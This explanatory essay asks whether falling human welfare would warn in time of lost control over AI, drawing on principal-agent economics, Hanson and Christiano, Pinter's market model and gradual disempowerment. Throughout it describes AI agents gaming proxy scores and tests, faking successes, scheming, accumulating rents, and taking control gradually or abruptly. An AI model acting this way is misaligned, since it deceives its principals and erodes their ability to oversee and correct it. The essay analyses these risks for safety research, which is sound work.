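# Whether falling human welfare would give timely warning before control over AI is lost

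## What a timely warning would require

People, companies and governments are handing more work and more decisions to artificial intelligence (AI) systems. If those systems serve people badly, one might expect people to become worse off, notice it, work out the cause and take the work back. Writers on AI risk disagree about whether this feedback would operate soon enough. Some worry that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state while output and living standards keep rising. Human welfare would then fall too late for the warning to help, or would never fall.

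Suppose a furniture maker lets an AI purchasing agent choose its suppliers and agree prices. The agent favours sellers whose ordering systems are easy for it to use, and the firm pays 6% more for timber than its competitors. Within a quarter or two, the overpayment shows up in the accounts as a lower profit margin. The finance director compares some invoices with quotes from other sellers, finds the pattern, and goes back to the old purchasing software. The loss appeared in a figure the owners already watched, and they could replace the agent at any time.

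Suppose AI systems take over more of a country's consequential decisions each year, such as which firms get credit, how hospitals divide their budgets, and which options a minister sees in a briefing. The systems do these jobs well. Incomes rise, people live longer, and surveys find them slightly more satisfied with their lives. After twenty years, parliament votes to return credit decisions to humans. But the banks no longer employ anyone who can make them, the software that prices loans also runs payments and tax collection, and the ministry's only advice on how to carry out the vote comes from the same AI systems. The vote changes nothing, and throughout those twenty years the national statistics never showed a bad year for anyone to investigate.

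### Agents that serve their principals badly

Economists would call the furniture maker's trouble a principal-agent problem. The principal is whoever delegates a task, and the agent is the person, firm or AI system that carries it out. Agency failure means that the principal gets less of what it wants because it cannot fully see or steer what the agent does. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, mentions hidden actions by the agent and noisy information about results among the things that make such relationships harder. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, combines this economic vocabulary with the law of agency to analyse AI systems that perform complex tasks with little human involvement. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, use "agency loss" to mean the gap between the outcome a principal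 intended and what the system does.

Agency failure need not leave anyone worse off than before. If the purchasing agent overpays for timber but saves the firm even more in staff time, profits rise, and the failure is that they could have risen further. The same holds for a whole society, so the argument depends on what welfare means. Welfare is how well people live in absolute terms: their real income and consumption, their health, and the life satisfaction they report. It falls when people live worse than they did earlier. If people have less than better AI systems would have given them, that is a real loss but not a fall in welfare, and a warning system that waits for welfare to fall will miss it.

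The agent may also collect an agency rent, which is what it gains beyond the least it would have accepted, because the principal cannot monitor it perfectly. For example, a company's buyer collects a rent by taking gifts from suppliers. In *What Can the Principal-Agent Literature Tell Us About AI?*, Carlier and Davidson discuss a scenario in which AI systems earn rents of ordinary size and, over time, use them to gain more total influence over the future than humans have. Humanity could be richer overall throughout this process.

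### Why welfare and control can move apart

Describing the country in the example requires two more quantities. The influence share is the fraction of resources and consequential decisions that humans still direct. Control over AI is the practical ability of humans to change or reverse what AI systems and AI-run institutions do. A low influence share does not by itself mean that humans have lost control. Shareholders in a large company make almost none of its decisions but can still dismiss the board. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, take a similar view of whole societies. They argue that people need not supervise every action as long as their institutions let them shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI operates. A country could therefore delegate a great deal and keep control, provided that people can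 still take decisions back when they try.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control more broadly, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, whether or not this involves commanding any AI system. This definition makes part of welfare a part of control, since people's goals include staying fed and healthy. The narrower meaning leaves open whether people could live well without control.

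It seems that humans could, at least in principle, lose control of AI without their welfare falling. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, describe four possible outcomes for a very powerful AI, based on whether humans control it and whether it is aligned (acts in line with human goals). In one outcome, humans have lost control, but the AI still acts in ways that improve their welfare. In the opposite outcome, the AI is sometimes hostile to human interests, but humans can step in and change its behaviour.

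A society can drift between the end states in the grid. If a tax authority replaces its assessors with an AI system, welfare may rise because refunds go out faster and with fewer mistakes, while control falls because fewer people each year could do the work without the system. Conversely, a government might require power companies to keep human operators in practice at running the power network by hand, which would increase control but slightly lower welfare by raising customers' bills. Measuring welfare therefore cannot replace measuring control, or vice versa, even though both may fall together when an AI system is harmful and hard to stop.

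### The point of no return

The point of no return is the time after which humans can no longer regain control, even if they agree that they want to. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) uses "loss of control" more broadly, for both temporary and permanent cases. It describes a first series of real incidents in 2026 as bounded, meaning that people could contain them, though perhaps at great cost. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control more strictly, as AI systems operating outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". Only loss of control in this stricter sense comes close to a point of no return.

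In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the think tank RAND, gave three reasons why people might not be able to regain control from AI. AI systems that already held power would have to decide to return it. People might no longer have the skills to take over, even given the chance. And once AI is part of many decision-making structures, removing it becomes very costly and complex. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a similar process, in which people give up control through many small delegations, each sensible on its own because it saves time or money.

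These obstacles grow gradually. Each further delegation makes a reversal somewhat harder, so the point of no return is probably a stretch of time, and people may be unable to date it until well afterwards. They could also wrongly conclude that it has passed. As Sienicki and Sienicki caution, a failure to recover by a particular date does not prove that recovery is impossible. Nor does political disagreement. If a legislature could rein in an AI system but spends six years arguing about it, it loses time but does not pass the point of no return during those years.

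### The timing condition

A warning from falling welfare is timely only if everything that has to follow it is complete before the point of no return. As a formula:

$$t_W + L_D + L_A + L_C < t_N$$

- $t_W$ is the date at which welfare first falls because of AI.
- $L_D$, the detection lag, is the time from that date until the people who could act know that welfare has fallen.
- $L_A$, the attribution lag, is the further time until they accept that AI is the cause and know roughly which systems or uses are responsible.
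- $L_C$, the correction lag, is the further time until they have changed or withdrawn those systems and the change has taken effect.
- $t_N$ is the point of no return, on the path society would follow if nobody corrected anything.

The three lags loosely match sensing, decision-making and intervention, the parts of what Chin and colleagues call a control loop. Delay can spoil each part. A lagging indicator confirms a trend only after it has happened. Decision-makers with too many options and too little time may put off choosing. Even a correct intervention can arrive late, as when a doctor prescribes the right antibiotic but the infection spreads before the pharmacy delivers the drug.

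For the furniture maker the sum of the lags comes to a few months, and there is no point of no return anywhere near. For the country, $t_W$ never arrives, so the condition fails however alert its statisticians are. Between these extremes the answer depends on a difference. Moving $t_W$ to the other side gives

$$t_N - t_W > L_D + L_A + L_C$$

so the time between the first harm and the point of no return has to exceed the three lags together. Ten years of lag would be harmless if that interval were thirty years, and fatal if it were five. One unfinished step is also enough to break the chain. If people see the decline at once but never agree on its cause, $L_A$ has no end, and a quick correction procedure is of no use to them.

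The formula's simplifications make a timely warning look harder to achieve in some ways and easier in others. Adding up the lags assumes that each step waits for the one before, but people may well suspect AI before the statistics confirm any decline. The steps then overlap and the total lag is shorter. Partial correction can also help. A halt to new delegations would not restore lost control, but it could push $t_N$ later and leave time for the rest of the work. But the lags probably lengthen as delegation proceeds. If AI systems compile the statistics, investigate the causes and administer the remedies, a decline that begins late will be harder to see and reverse than one that begins early.

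$t_W$ also depends on whose welfare is measured. Workers in one occupation may lose income years before any national average moves, so a government that tracks such groups separately gets an earlier $t_W$. It also gets more false alarms, because some occupation is always in decline for reasons unrelated to AI. Acting on weaker evidence shortens $L_D$ and $L_A$ but likewise increases false alarms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the general form of this trade-off an "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act early may choose ineffective or even harmful measures, while those who wait for stronger evidence may leave society exposed.

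### Three orders of events

Whether the condition can hold at all depends on which comes first, the fall in welfare or the loss of influence and control.

**Welfare falls first.** This is the furniture maker's experience on a larger scale. AI systems in medicine, finance or public administration do their jobs badly enough that people become poorer, sicker or less satisfied while humans still direct most resources and can still replace the systems. A welfare warning is most useful in this case because people have both a signal and the means to respond to it. It can still fail if the lags are too long or the point of no return follows the first harm too closely.

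**Influence falls first, while welfare rises.** This is the country's experience. The process is usually called gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over the economy, culture and states in small steps, without a sudden takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) calls the milder form, in which people keep their wealth while their share of influence shrinks, relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people also become unable to secure what they need. If welfare never falls, there is no warning. A decline that begins well before the point of no return could still prompt a correction, although people would attempt it with a smaller share of influence than they once had. If the decline begins after that point, the warning would be accurate but too late for anyone to act on.

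**Humans lose control abruptly, with no earlier decline.** One or more AI systems take control while living standards are steady or rising. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI development, argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that a takeover might come before world economic growth speeds up, in which case economic figures would look ordinary until it happened. Falling welfare cannot give timely warning in this case, because welfare would fall only after humans had lost control, if it fell at all.

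The line between gradual and abrupt loss of control is not always clear. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) includes an accumulative form, in which threats and vulnerabilities build up slowly until a trigger occurs and control is lost at once. In the welfare data, this would look the same as an abrupt loss, but a measure of the build-up might have detected the danger years earlier.

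The three orders also don't depend on whether AI systems work against people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes active loss of control from passive loss, in which broad adoption undermines human control because people rely too heavily on AI for decisions and other important functions. Passive loss most naturally fits the order in which influence falls first, but heavy reliance on a poor system could just as well hurt people early, and AI systems that actively resist control could do so slowly enough to cause visible damage before control is lost. Different parts of one society may also follow different orders at the same time. Workers could see their wages drop soon after AI enters their trade, while there is still plenty of time to respond, but the ministries that would have to respond could already be handing their own decisions to AI and seeing only better service.

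## The case that badly serving AI would be noticed and dropped

The furniture maker's trouble with its purchasing agent was ordinary. Firms regularly lose money to careless suppliers, self-serving managers and poor software, and they usually find out and change something while doing so is still cheap. Some people who have thought about AI risk expect AI agents to follow the same pattern. They argue that even very capable agents rarely take so much that the people they act for end up worse off, and that people stop using agents they cannot hold to agreed terms.

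### Hanson's argument

Robin Hanson wrote *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* in 2019 in response to the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who had described a future in which AI systems pursue easily measured goals until human intentions no longer steer society. Hanson read this as a forecast that, as AI systems grew more capable, they would collect so much more rent, and their principals would lose so much more through agency failure, that people would end up catastrophically worse off.

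Hanson first objects that if people do twice as much through agents and get about twice the value, they plausibly also lose about twice as much to agency failure, while the agents collect about twice the rent. A firm that earns 100 through its agents and forgoes 10 would then earn 200 and forgo 20, which still leaves it far better off. For people to become worse off in absolute terms, losses would have to grow much faster than the activity, and Hanson knew of no support for that in the academic work on agency.

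Hanson lists many conditions that economists have identified as making agents harder to manage, and greater intelligence is not among them. The conditions include hidden actions, noisy results, impatience, risk aversion, agents who are hard to replace or can easily coordinate with each other, and principals who can threaten more extreme outcomes. Most models already assume that agents are as smart as they could be, because they reason perfectly, and the rents in those models are usually modest.

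Hanson imagines a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs advisers to manage a fortune or a kingdom. The child presumably can't check much of their work. Even so, Hanson thinks it far from obvious that the child does worse on average by choosing a more capable adviser, or when the whole pool of advisers becomes more capable. He finds it even less obvious that the most capable advisers possible would leave the child as badly off as possible, and he suspects the opposite.

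Hanson concludes that anyone who thinks the relationship between humans and AI differs radically from the ones economists have studied needs to argue for that view. He counted 234,000 papers on Google Scholar with the keyword "principal-agent". He adds that even unusually severe agency problems would not justify trying to solve them long before anyone knows the details. That last point was stronger in 2019 than it is now, when firms run AI agents every day.

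Hanson also sets aside a separate, older worry that AI systems might earn and save until they own most capital. His argument is only about whether bad service would leave people worse off. If he is right, bad service would not lower welfare, so there would be no decline to serve as a warning.

The step about intelligence seems most open to attack on its condition of "all else equal". A smarter agent will often know things its principal does not and do things its principal cannot follow. Hanson's own list of conditions that make agency harder includes both hidden information and hidden actions. So the list could support either side, depending on how much harder monitoring becomes as agents improve.

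### What hidden effort costs

The standard hidden-effort model shows how much depends on monitoring. Suppose a shipping company hires an agent to win a contract worth 300. The agent can work hard, at a cost of 10, or coast at no cost. It wins the contract with probability 0.9 if it works hard and 0.5 if it coasts. The company sees only whether the agent won, so it pays a bonus $B$ for success and nothing for failure. The company cannot fine the agent, the agent has no better offer elsewhere, and neither side minds risk.

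The agent works hard only if doing so pays at least as well as coasting:

$$0.9B - 10 \ge 0.5B \quad\Rightarrow\quad B \ge \frac{10}{0.9-0.5} = 25$$

With a bonus of 25, the agent expects 22.5 in pay, 12.5 more than its effort costs. This surplus is its agency rent. The company expects to gain $0.9 \times (300-25) = 247.5$. If it could watch the agent work, it would pay 10 for the effort and keep 260, so being unable to watch loses the company 12.5, the same amount as the agent's rent.

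Hanson's point about scale holds in this example. If the value of success doubles to 600 and the cost of effort doubles to 20, the bonus is 50, and the rent and the company's gain also double, to 25 and 495.

Now suppose that an agent who coasts wins the contract 70% of the time. Success is then weaker evidence of effort, so the company has to offer a larger bonus to make hard work worthwhile.

| | Coasting succeeds 50% of the time | Coasting succeeds 70% of the time |
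|---|---|---|
| Bonus needed | 25 | 50 |
| Agent's rent | 12.5 | 35 |
| Company's expected gain | 247.5 | 225 |
| Company's gain if it pays no bonus | 150 | 210 |

The rent nearly triples, and the company still gains 225. If it earned 100 from such contracts before it hired any agent, it is much better off in both columns. A company that moved from the first column to the second over a few years might notice that its gain had fallen by 22.5. But if the value of a contract rose from 300 to 325 in the same period, its gain would be $0.9 \times (325-50) = 247.5$, the same as before. Growth of about 8% would therefore hide the change, so rents can build up without a visible loss.

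The model also limits the rent an agent can collect, which favours Hanson. Once coasting succeeds more than about 73% of the time, the company does better to pay no bonus and accept a lazy agent, and the rent disappears. With these numbers, the rent never exceeds about 42. But this limit holds only because the company knows both probabilities and can calculate the effect of its bonus. A principal who understands the deal that well never accepts one that leaves it worse off than having no agent, so the principal cannot be ruined in this model, whatever happens to the rents.

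Whether AI agents would collect such rents is an open question. In their 2020 essay on the agency literature, Carlier and Davidson suggest that compute could replace wages, and that the rent would be any extra compute a system can use for its own purposes. They expect rents to rise if smarter agents are harder to monitor or take on more complex tasks. Competition tends to lower rents, because copying an AI system is much easier than training another worker, and a principal with many candidates can pick the one with the smallest incentive problem. If effort cost a rival agent only 4, the shipping company could cut the bonus from 25 to 10, which would reduce the rent to 5 and raise the company's gain to 261.

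Carlier and Davidson originally wrote that agents would inevitably extract some rent. They weakened this to "could" after a reader, Wei Dai, pointed to a model in which the rent is zero despite diverging interests and imperfect monitoring, because the principal has all the bargaining power. The rent in the shipping example is also zero if the company can charge the agent 12.5 up front for the job. Carlier and Davidson also note that people switch some AI systems off after each run, which limits how much rent those systems could keep from one run to the next.

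### Whether people would stop using AI they cannot bind

Economists' models usually assume that the shipping company can rely on its agent not to keep the contract's proceeds and disappear. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) describes the ideal arrangement as a complete contract, which fixes the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance. A court might enforce the contract, or private parties might do so by imposing social sanctions or ending a valuable relationship. Either way, somebody has to be able to penalise an agent that breaks the terms.

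Stuart Armstrong's *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* (2019) uses Hanson's own example to press this point. Edward V of England lost his throne, and probably his life, to his protector Richard III. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, reigned for 36 days before his main administrator deposed him. Armstrong argues that economists study agents in places where institutions punish flagrant abuse, and that Hanson's reassurance holds only if institutions or rivals can also restrain powerful AI systems.

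The deposed monarchs are weaker evidence than they seem because Armstrong doesn't say how often rulers are deposed. One commenter on Armstrong's essay objected that anyone can collect spectacular betrayals, and that the relevant figure is how often child rulers lose their thrones compared with adult rulers. If the rates are similar, a wide gap in wisdom between ruler and adviser may not add much danger. Another commenter thought Hanson had addressed averages when the worry was about extremes. On this view, more capable agents might make the successes better and the failures more damaging, and a single sufficiently bad failure could outweigh many good advisers.

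Carlier and Davidson give a different reply to Armstrong, which they credit to the researcher Ben Garfinkel. They argue that if people could not enforce contracts with AI systems, they would soon notice and stop using them. So where people do use AI, we should expect contracts to be enforceable. They make an exception for cases where human institutions are too weak to punish an AI system, for example because its capabilities grew very fast.

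If Garfinkel is right, all three lags in the timing condition are short, because people quickly see the breach, identify the system that committed it, and withdraw that system. But a commenter on the essay called the claim plausible but debatable, and gave several reasons to doubt it. Realising promptly that an AI system serves people badly depends on trial and error, which requires failures that people can see and survive. A system that behaved well until nobody could stop it would provide no such failures. People who were steadily getting richer might also have little reason to stop using AI, and Christiano himself thinks that people could become richer while losing influence.

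The commenter's most practical objection is that people may notice the problem and keep using the AI anyway. Suppose an insurer discovers that its claims system ignores instructions in 2% of cases. These failures cost it $3 million a year, but the system saves $20 million a year in staff costs. The insurer knows it can't make the system comply, but it would lose $17 million a year by dropping it. The commenter thought that tolerating such failures could still end in disaster, through rare events nobody had allowed for, pressure from competitors, or harm to future generations. The commenter still accepted that trial and error gives some reason to expect enforceable terms where people use AI.

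Another exchange under the essay was about what a contract with an AI system would be. One commenter expected people to delegate by shaping a system's motivations, much as they now delegate to computers by writing software, and hardly ever by drafting legal agreements. Carlier and Davidson agreed that both meanings of "contract" matter. If the motivation is the contract, the system breaches it by wanting something slightly different from what its owner intended, and the owner could easily take longer to discover that than an unpaid invoice.

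Garfinkel's claim seems strongest for tasks that people repeat often, with results they can check and a substitute readily available. The furniture maker's purchasing is one such task. The claim is weakest for services whose quality takes years to show, and it fails for anyone who can no longer do without AI.

Carlier and Davidson report that Garfinkel also drew on history. Since the industrial revolution, people have relied on more and more proxies, meaning measurable stand-ins for what they want, and have optimised them harder, yet life has kept getting better. Garfinkel thought this made it less plausible that heavier use of proxies would leave people worse off in absolute terms.

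This long run of evidence makes it hard to believe that optimising proxies must make people poorer. But throughout that time people were doing the optimising, and other people could complain, resign, sue or vote. The overall trend doesn't show whether the proxies were harmless or whether they were harmful and people kept correcting them. The trend also covers only welfare, and if AI continues it, $t_W$ never comes.

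### Why the agency literature settles little

Carlier and Davidson wanted to know whether the models behind Hanson's argument resemble the case of a human principal with an AI agent. They searched the literature and asked several economists, and concluded that existing work provides little evidence either way.

The biggest difficulty is that economists rarely model a weak principal with a more capable agent. Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. The microeconomist Takuro Yamashita told them that such models are possible, but that economists' usual questions have not required them. Work on exploitative contracts, for instance, typically studies an individual who makes mistakes when dealing with a more capable firm, but the firm is the principal. This weakens Hanson's step about intelligence. A model in which both sides are perfectly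 rational cannot show what happens as the gap in ability between them widens. Economists would therefore be unlikely to have found that smarter agents are worse, even if they were.

The results are also sensitive to the assumptions. In the shipping example, changing one probability from 0.5 to 0.7 nearly tripled the rent. Carlier and Davidson quote a standard textbook, *Contract Theory*, on how economists can derive very few general results about the best form of contract. Carlier and Davidson therefore don't expect a general answer to how large AI rents will be, since their size would depend on the task and many other details.

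Another assumption is that contracts can be enforced. The same textbook considers parties in a market economy whose courts enforce any lawful contract perfectly. Some economists study contracts without courts, in which each side keeps its word because it wants the other's business again. Carlier and Davidson doubt that wanting repeat business would restrain an AI system that police and armies could not. Such a system might do better by copying itself, coercing people or cooperating with other AI systems.

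Finally, most models assume that the principal knows every action available to the agent. Suppose the shipping company's agent has a third option that the company has never thought of, which is to fake a won contract at no cost to itself. The fraud will cost the company 1,000 several years later. Faking earns the agent the bonus of 25 for certain, while honest work earns it 12.5 on average after the cost of effort. So the agent fakes the contract, and the company records a success and concludes that its bonus is working.

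The microeconomist Daniel Garrett gave Carlier and Davidson a more extreme case. A principal rewards an AI system for reducing carbon dioxide and assumes the only way to do so is to capture carbon. If some other chemical reaction would also reduce it but would indirectly kill everyone, the principal has given the system an incentive to kill everyone. Garrett thought that economists pay little attention to such models because the conclusion follows so immediately from the assumptions. He thought the literature should not be taken to show that such perverse incentives cannot occur.

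Even a complete theory of rents would leave out some harms. If an agent spends its wages on a gun and later shoots the principal, the rent includes only the agent's excess pay, not the harm from the shooting. Carlier and Davidson suggest that military security may be a closer comparison than employment, since guards have killed the leaders they were protecting.

Hanson disagreed in a reply beneath the essay, saying that people can complain about unproven assumptions and sensitive conclusions in any field of theory. He argued that real agency relationships surely involve plenty of unawareness already, so if it were an important source of failure, economists would have had every reason to model it. He also rejected the idea that a model is useless because its conclusions follow easily, since the same is true of supply and demand. He said he had not claimed that the literature provides strong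 evidence against very high rents, only that the burden of argument falls on those who expect AI to be radically different.

Carlier and Davidson conceded part of this. They accepted that it counts against a scenario if it requires unawareness far beyond ordinary human experience, but they thought such unawareness would follow fairly naturally from a sudden and very large gap in intelligence. Hanson's demand for an explicit argument seems fair, but he can't use models in which principals understand everything as evidence about principals who don't.

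More recent work applies agency theory directly to AI. Rauba and colleagues use it to analyse scheming, in which AI agents secretly pursue their own goals. They find that some of the new terms for such behaviour describe things already defined in mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for self-interested participants. An economist at the Bank for International Settlements has built misaligned agents into a model of a whole economy.

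### What markets punish and what they leave alone

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, asks whether competition can restrain AI agents that owners cannot fully direct. In his basic model, many identical firms each own a quantity $A$ of AI capacity. Each firm's AI agent divides this capacity between useful work, $a$, and an unauthorised task, $b$. The firm then hires workers, whose labour it combines with the AI's useful work. The unauthorised task earns the agent a proxy score. For example, the agent might write software that passes a test but does not do what the owner needs. The owner knows what the agent values but can't enforce how it uses the capacity.

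The agent chooses $b$ to maximise

$$m(X)\,\Pi(A-b) + \psi \log\left(1+\frac{b}{b_0}\right)$$

- $\Pi(A-b)$ is the firm's profit from the capacity left for useful work.
- $\psi$ is the weight that the agent places on its proxy score, and $b_0$ governs how quickly extra diversion stops adding to that score.
- $X$ is total diversion across all firms.
- $m(X)$ is the share of profits that people expect to keep, given the risk of a disaster that hits every firm.

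The probability of that disaster is $q(X) = 1 - e^{-\xi X}$, where $\xi$ measures how strongly diversion raises the risk. If it happens, only a fraction $\rho$ of output survives, so $m = 1 - q + \rho q$. Pinter has two kinds of event in mind. An agent's unauthorised actions may damage systems outside its own firm, and he cites the July 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A disruption may also spread between firms through systems they share.

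Markets discourage diversion through prices. When agents across the economy divert more capacity, firms have less useful AI for people to work with, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour and scarcer AI services both make the remaining useful capacity more valuable. Because agents put some weight on profit, this draws them back towards useful work. In one of Pinter's numerical examples, another unit of useful capacity would be worth about 74% more if agents diverted half of all capacity than if they diverted none. If wages stayed the same, it would be worth about 59% more.

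In the basic model, discipline comes from the agent's own concern for profit rather than from people noticing bad service and dropping it, so an agent indifferent to profit would not respond. Nobody dismisses an agent or changes supplier, and firms cannot produce anything without useful AI. Owners understand their agents' goals exactly, so the detection and attribution steps of the timing condition take no time, yet diversion continues uncorrected.

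The risk of a shared disaster weakens the discipline of prices. A disaster would reduce profits but not the proxy score, so an agent that expects one has less reason to do useful work. For example, an agent can get credit for passing a test today even if the software earns nothing tomorrow. Diverting effort from useful work to the score raises the risk of disaster, and a higher risk encourages more diversion. Pinter measures this loop with a feedback coefficient. The restraining forces are stronger than the feedback when the coefficient is below 1, but when it is above 1, a small increase in expected diversion causes a larger increase in actual diversion.

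Because of this loop, the same economy can settle in different states. In Pinter's example, with capacity set at 1, diversion can be about 0.03, 0.35 or 0.87 with the same firms and the same agent objectives. Small errors in what agents expect tend to die out around the low and high values and to grow around the middle one. People can expect to keep about 86% of output in the low state but about 2% in the high state, because disaster is almost certain there. The example is deliberately severe, since the disaster destroys 99% of output.

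Economic figures would also give little warning in this example. The good state exists only while the weight on the proxy score stays below about 0.0272, and in the example it is 0.023. Just below the threshold, agents in the good state divert about 15% of capacity, and output (before any disaster) is only about 3% lower than with no diversion. Just above it, the only possible state has agents diverting about 90% of capacity, with output more than a third lower than with no diversion. The probability of disaster is a much better signal, since it has risen to about 54% just below the threshold, but no national accounts record it. Pinter does not model how an economy would move from one state to the other or how long that would take.

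Private investors make the shared risk worse. When an owner installs more AI capacity, it allows for the share its own agent will divert. It ignores the effect on everyone else's risk of disaster, the extra diversion that this risk encourages, and the rise in wages when all firms expand, which weakens the restraint that prices provide. In the one-sector illustration, competition leads firms to install 1 unit of capacity when about 0.86 would be best for people. A small coordinated cut would raise welfare, but no single firm has a reason to cut alone.

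So markets punish diversion to the extent that it reduces the useful output of the agent's own firm, but largely not for the harm it does to everyone else. The purchasing agent that overpays for timber is the kind of failure markets punish. If an agent passes its tests while slightly raising the chance of a failure in shared payment systems, most of the harm falls on others, and its owner might see nothing wrong in the accounts.

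This does not imply that a general tax on AI is justified. With two sectors, such as software and consumer devices, more AI capacity in one can make the other's product relatively scarce. The higher price then draws the second sector's agents back to useful work. In Pinter's numerical example, a small charge on capacity in one sector raises welfare, a charge on the other lowers it, and a charge on both raises it. This possibility disappears if customers can easily substitute one product for the other.

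Better checking by owners is also only a partial answer. If every firm pays for hidden tests that reduce the reward for faking success, useful production grows and wages rise, which makes useful AI work less profitable and undoes part of the benefit. Extra checking alone therefore does not necessarily raise welfare. But in Pinter's one-sector model, shifting a little spending from new capacity to checking does raise welfare, because the agents divert less and the common risk falls.

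Handing many firms' agents to a single controller, such as one large AI provider, could encourage or discourage useful work. A controller of that size recognises that diversion endangers the profits of all its clients, which encourages useful work, but also that diversion holds down the wages they pay, which discourages it.

In one extension of the model, Pinter lets AI take over a larger share of tasks while holding capacity fixed. As the labor share (the fraction of output paid to workers) falls from 65% to 55%, output rises by about 5% and wages fall by about 11%. Yet agents divert less of their capacity, 6.6% instead of 11.4%, because useful work has become more rewarding. Workers' pay would fall while AI systems served their owners better, so someone who took lower wages as a sign of misbehaving AI would be wrong.

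The other extension follows the economy over time. A disaster that destroys 20% of income leaves households with less to invest, so AI capacity is 20% lower in the next period. Useful AI becomes scarcer, agents divert less, and the probability of another disaster falls from 4.88% to 2.97%. If no further disaster occurs, households rebuild the capacity, and diversion and risk rise again. The risk falls temporarily without anyone learning anything or correcting the agents.

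Pinter also asked four AI models to assess a hypothetical population of 10,000 software firms over one year, to get a sense of realistic magnitudes. Their twelve central assessments imply that agents divert between about 1% and 6.6% of capacity, with a 0.1% to 1.3% chance of a common disaster. Risk feedback adds almost nothing, and there is only one possible state in each case. However, the low diversion is mostly an input, because the AI models estimated how much agents would divert if there were no common risk. The models also supplied 36 scenarios, including two in which the chance of a common disaster is about 68% and 83%. Pinter suggests replacing such judgments with data on how much capacity agents actually divert and how they respond to prices and reward rules. He also proposes extending the model to let firms choose between competing AI providers, so that they could drop a bad one.

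## How influence can shrink while living standards rise

Hanson criticised Paul Christiano's forecast in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, but Christiano doesn't dispute much of Hanson's argument. When Carlier and Davidson asked him about it for *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, he said his scenario doesn't need extremely high rents. He thinks access to AI would probably make people richer in absolute terms, but he worries that their share of influence over the future would shrink.

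### Christiano's reply to Hanson

Christiano argues that humans as a group have had no competitor until now, and that agency rents gradually enrich a new one, AI. He compares this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms as long as the two countries avoid conflict.

Ordinary rents can add up to a lot if AI systems save them. Suppose people own wealth of 100, which grows by 4% a year after they have paid for everything they consume. AI systems start with nothing, collect rents worth 1% of human wealth each year, and reinvest them at an annual return of 10%. After about 35 years, the AI systems own as much as people do, and people are nearly four times as rich as they were at the start. This example assumes that AI systems can keep what they earn, and the result depends heavily on how much people save. If human wealth also grew by 10% a year, the AI systems would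 need about 110 years to catch up.

Carlier and Davidson say they are not sure why anyone should care about the fraction of influence rather than the total. They guess that influence is zero-sum and resources are finite, so a smaller fraction eventually means a smaller total. Suppose a town wants to buy a neighbouring valley and keep it as farmland. The town's budget has doubled in twenty years, but an AI-run firm with ten times as much money outbids it and the valley becomes a data centre. The town can still use its extra money to buy plenty of things that factories can make more of.

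Christiano allows that conflict with AI systems, either military or over scarce resources, could make people worse off in absolute terms. But welfare would fall only after the AI systems had become rich enough to compete.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes what relative disempowerment could look like in the economy. Labor's share of income drifts towards zero, but people still benefit from growth because they own capital or receive government transfers. Almost all economic activity might eventually serve AI operations, for example by building computing infrastructure for calculations that no human understands.

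Absolute disempowerment could happen even in an economy that still looks rich. AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities unaffordable. Or human customers might become such a small part of the market that firms stop maintaining the supply chains people depend on. Entertainment and some other things could stay very cheap.

Relative disempowerment can hide the approach of absolute disempowerment because early income figures look the same whether or not absolute disempowerment follows. A family whose income rises by 2% a year for a decade can't tell from its bank statements whether the next decade will bring similar growth or a squeeze on land and energy. Relative disempowerment also doesn't have to lead to absolute disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a future in which people remain numerous and materially prosperous but have permanently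 lost meaningful influence.

### A shrinking share of a growing output

Let $Y$ be total output and $h$ the human share, meaning the fraction of output that people receive through wages, capital they own and transfers. This is roughly the resource half of the influence share. The labor share is narrower, since it covers only pay. If people consume everything they receive, human consumption is

$$C = hY$$

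If output grows at a yearly rate $g$ and the human share shrinks at a yearly rate $d$, then

$$\frac{C_{t+1}}{C_t} = (1+g)(1-d)$$

Consumption rises whenever this product is above 1, which means roughly whenever output grows faster than the share shrinks.

Suppose the human share of output starts at 60% and shrinks by 7% a year while output grows by 10% a year. Human consumption then grows by 2.3% a year, since $1.10 \times 0.93 = 1.023$. After 12 years the human share is about 25% and human consumption is about 31% higher. If output started at 100, the part that goes to people has risen from 60 to 79, and the part that goes elsewhere from 40 to 235.

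If output grows by 3% a year, the factor is $1.03 \times 0.93 = 0.958$. Consumption falls by about 4% a year from the start, so people have a reason to investigate almost at once. In every row below, the human share after 12 years is 25%.

| Output growth per year | Change in consumption per year | Consumption after 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | −4.2% | 40% lower |
| 5% | −2.4% | 25% lower |
| 7.5% | about zero | about the same |
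| 10% | +2.3% | 31% higher |
| 18% | +9.7% | about three times as high |

Falling welfare therefore gives the best warning when growth is slow. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows how fast the human share would shrink. Growth and the decline in that share are probably connected, because the same automation could cause both. The first row describes AI that displaces people quickly without producing much more than they did. AI that is very good at its work belongs nearer the bottom of the table, where the warning is weakest.

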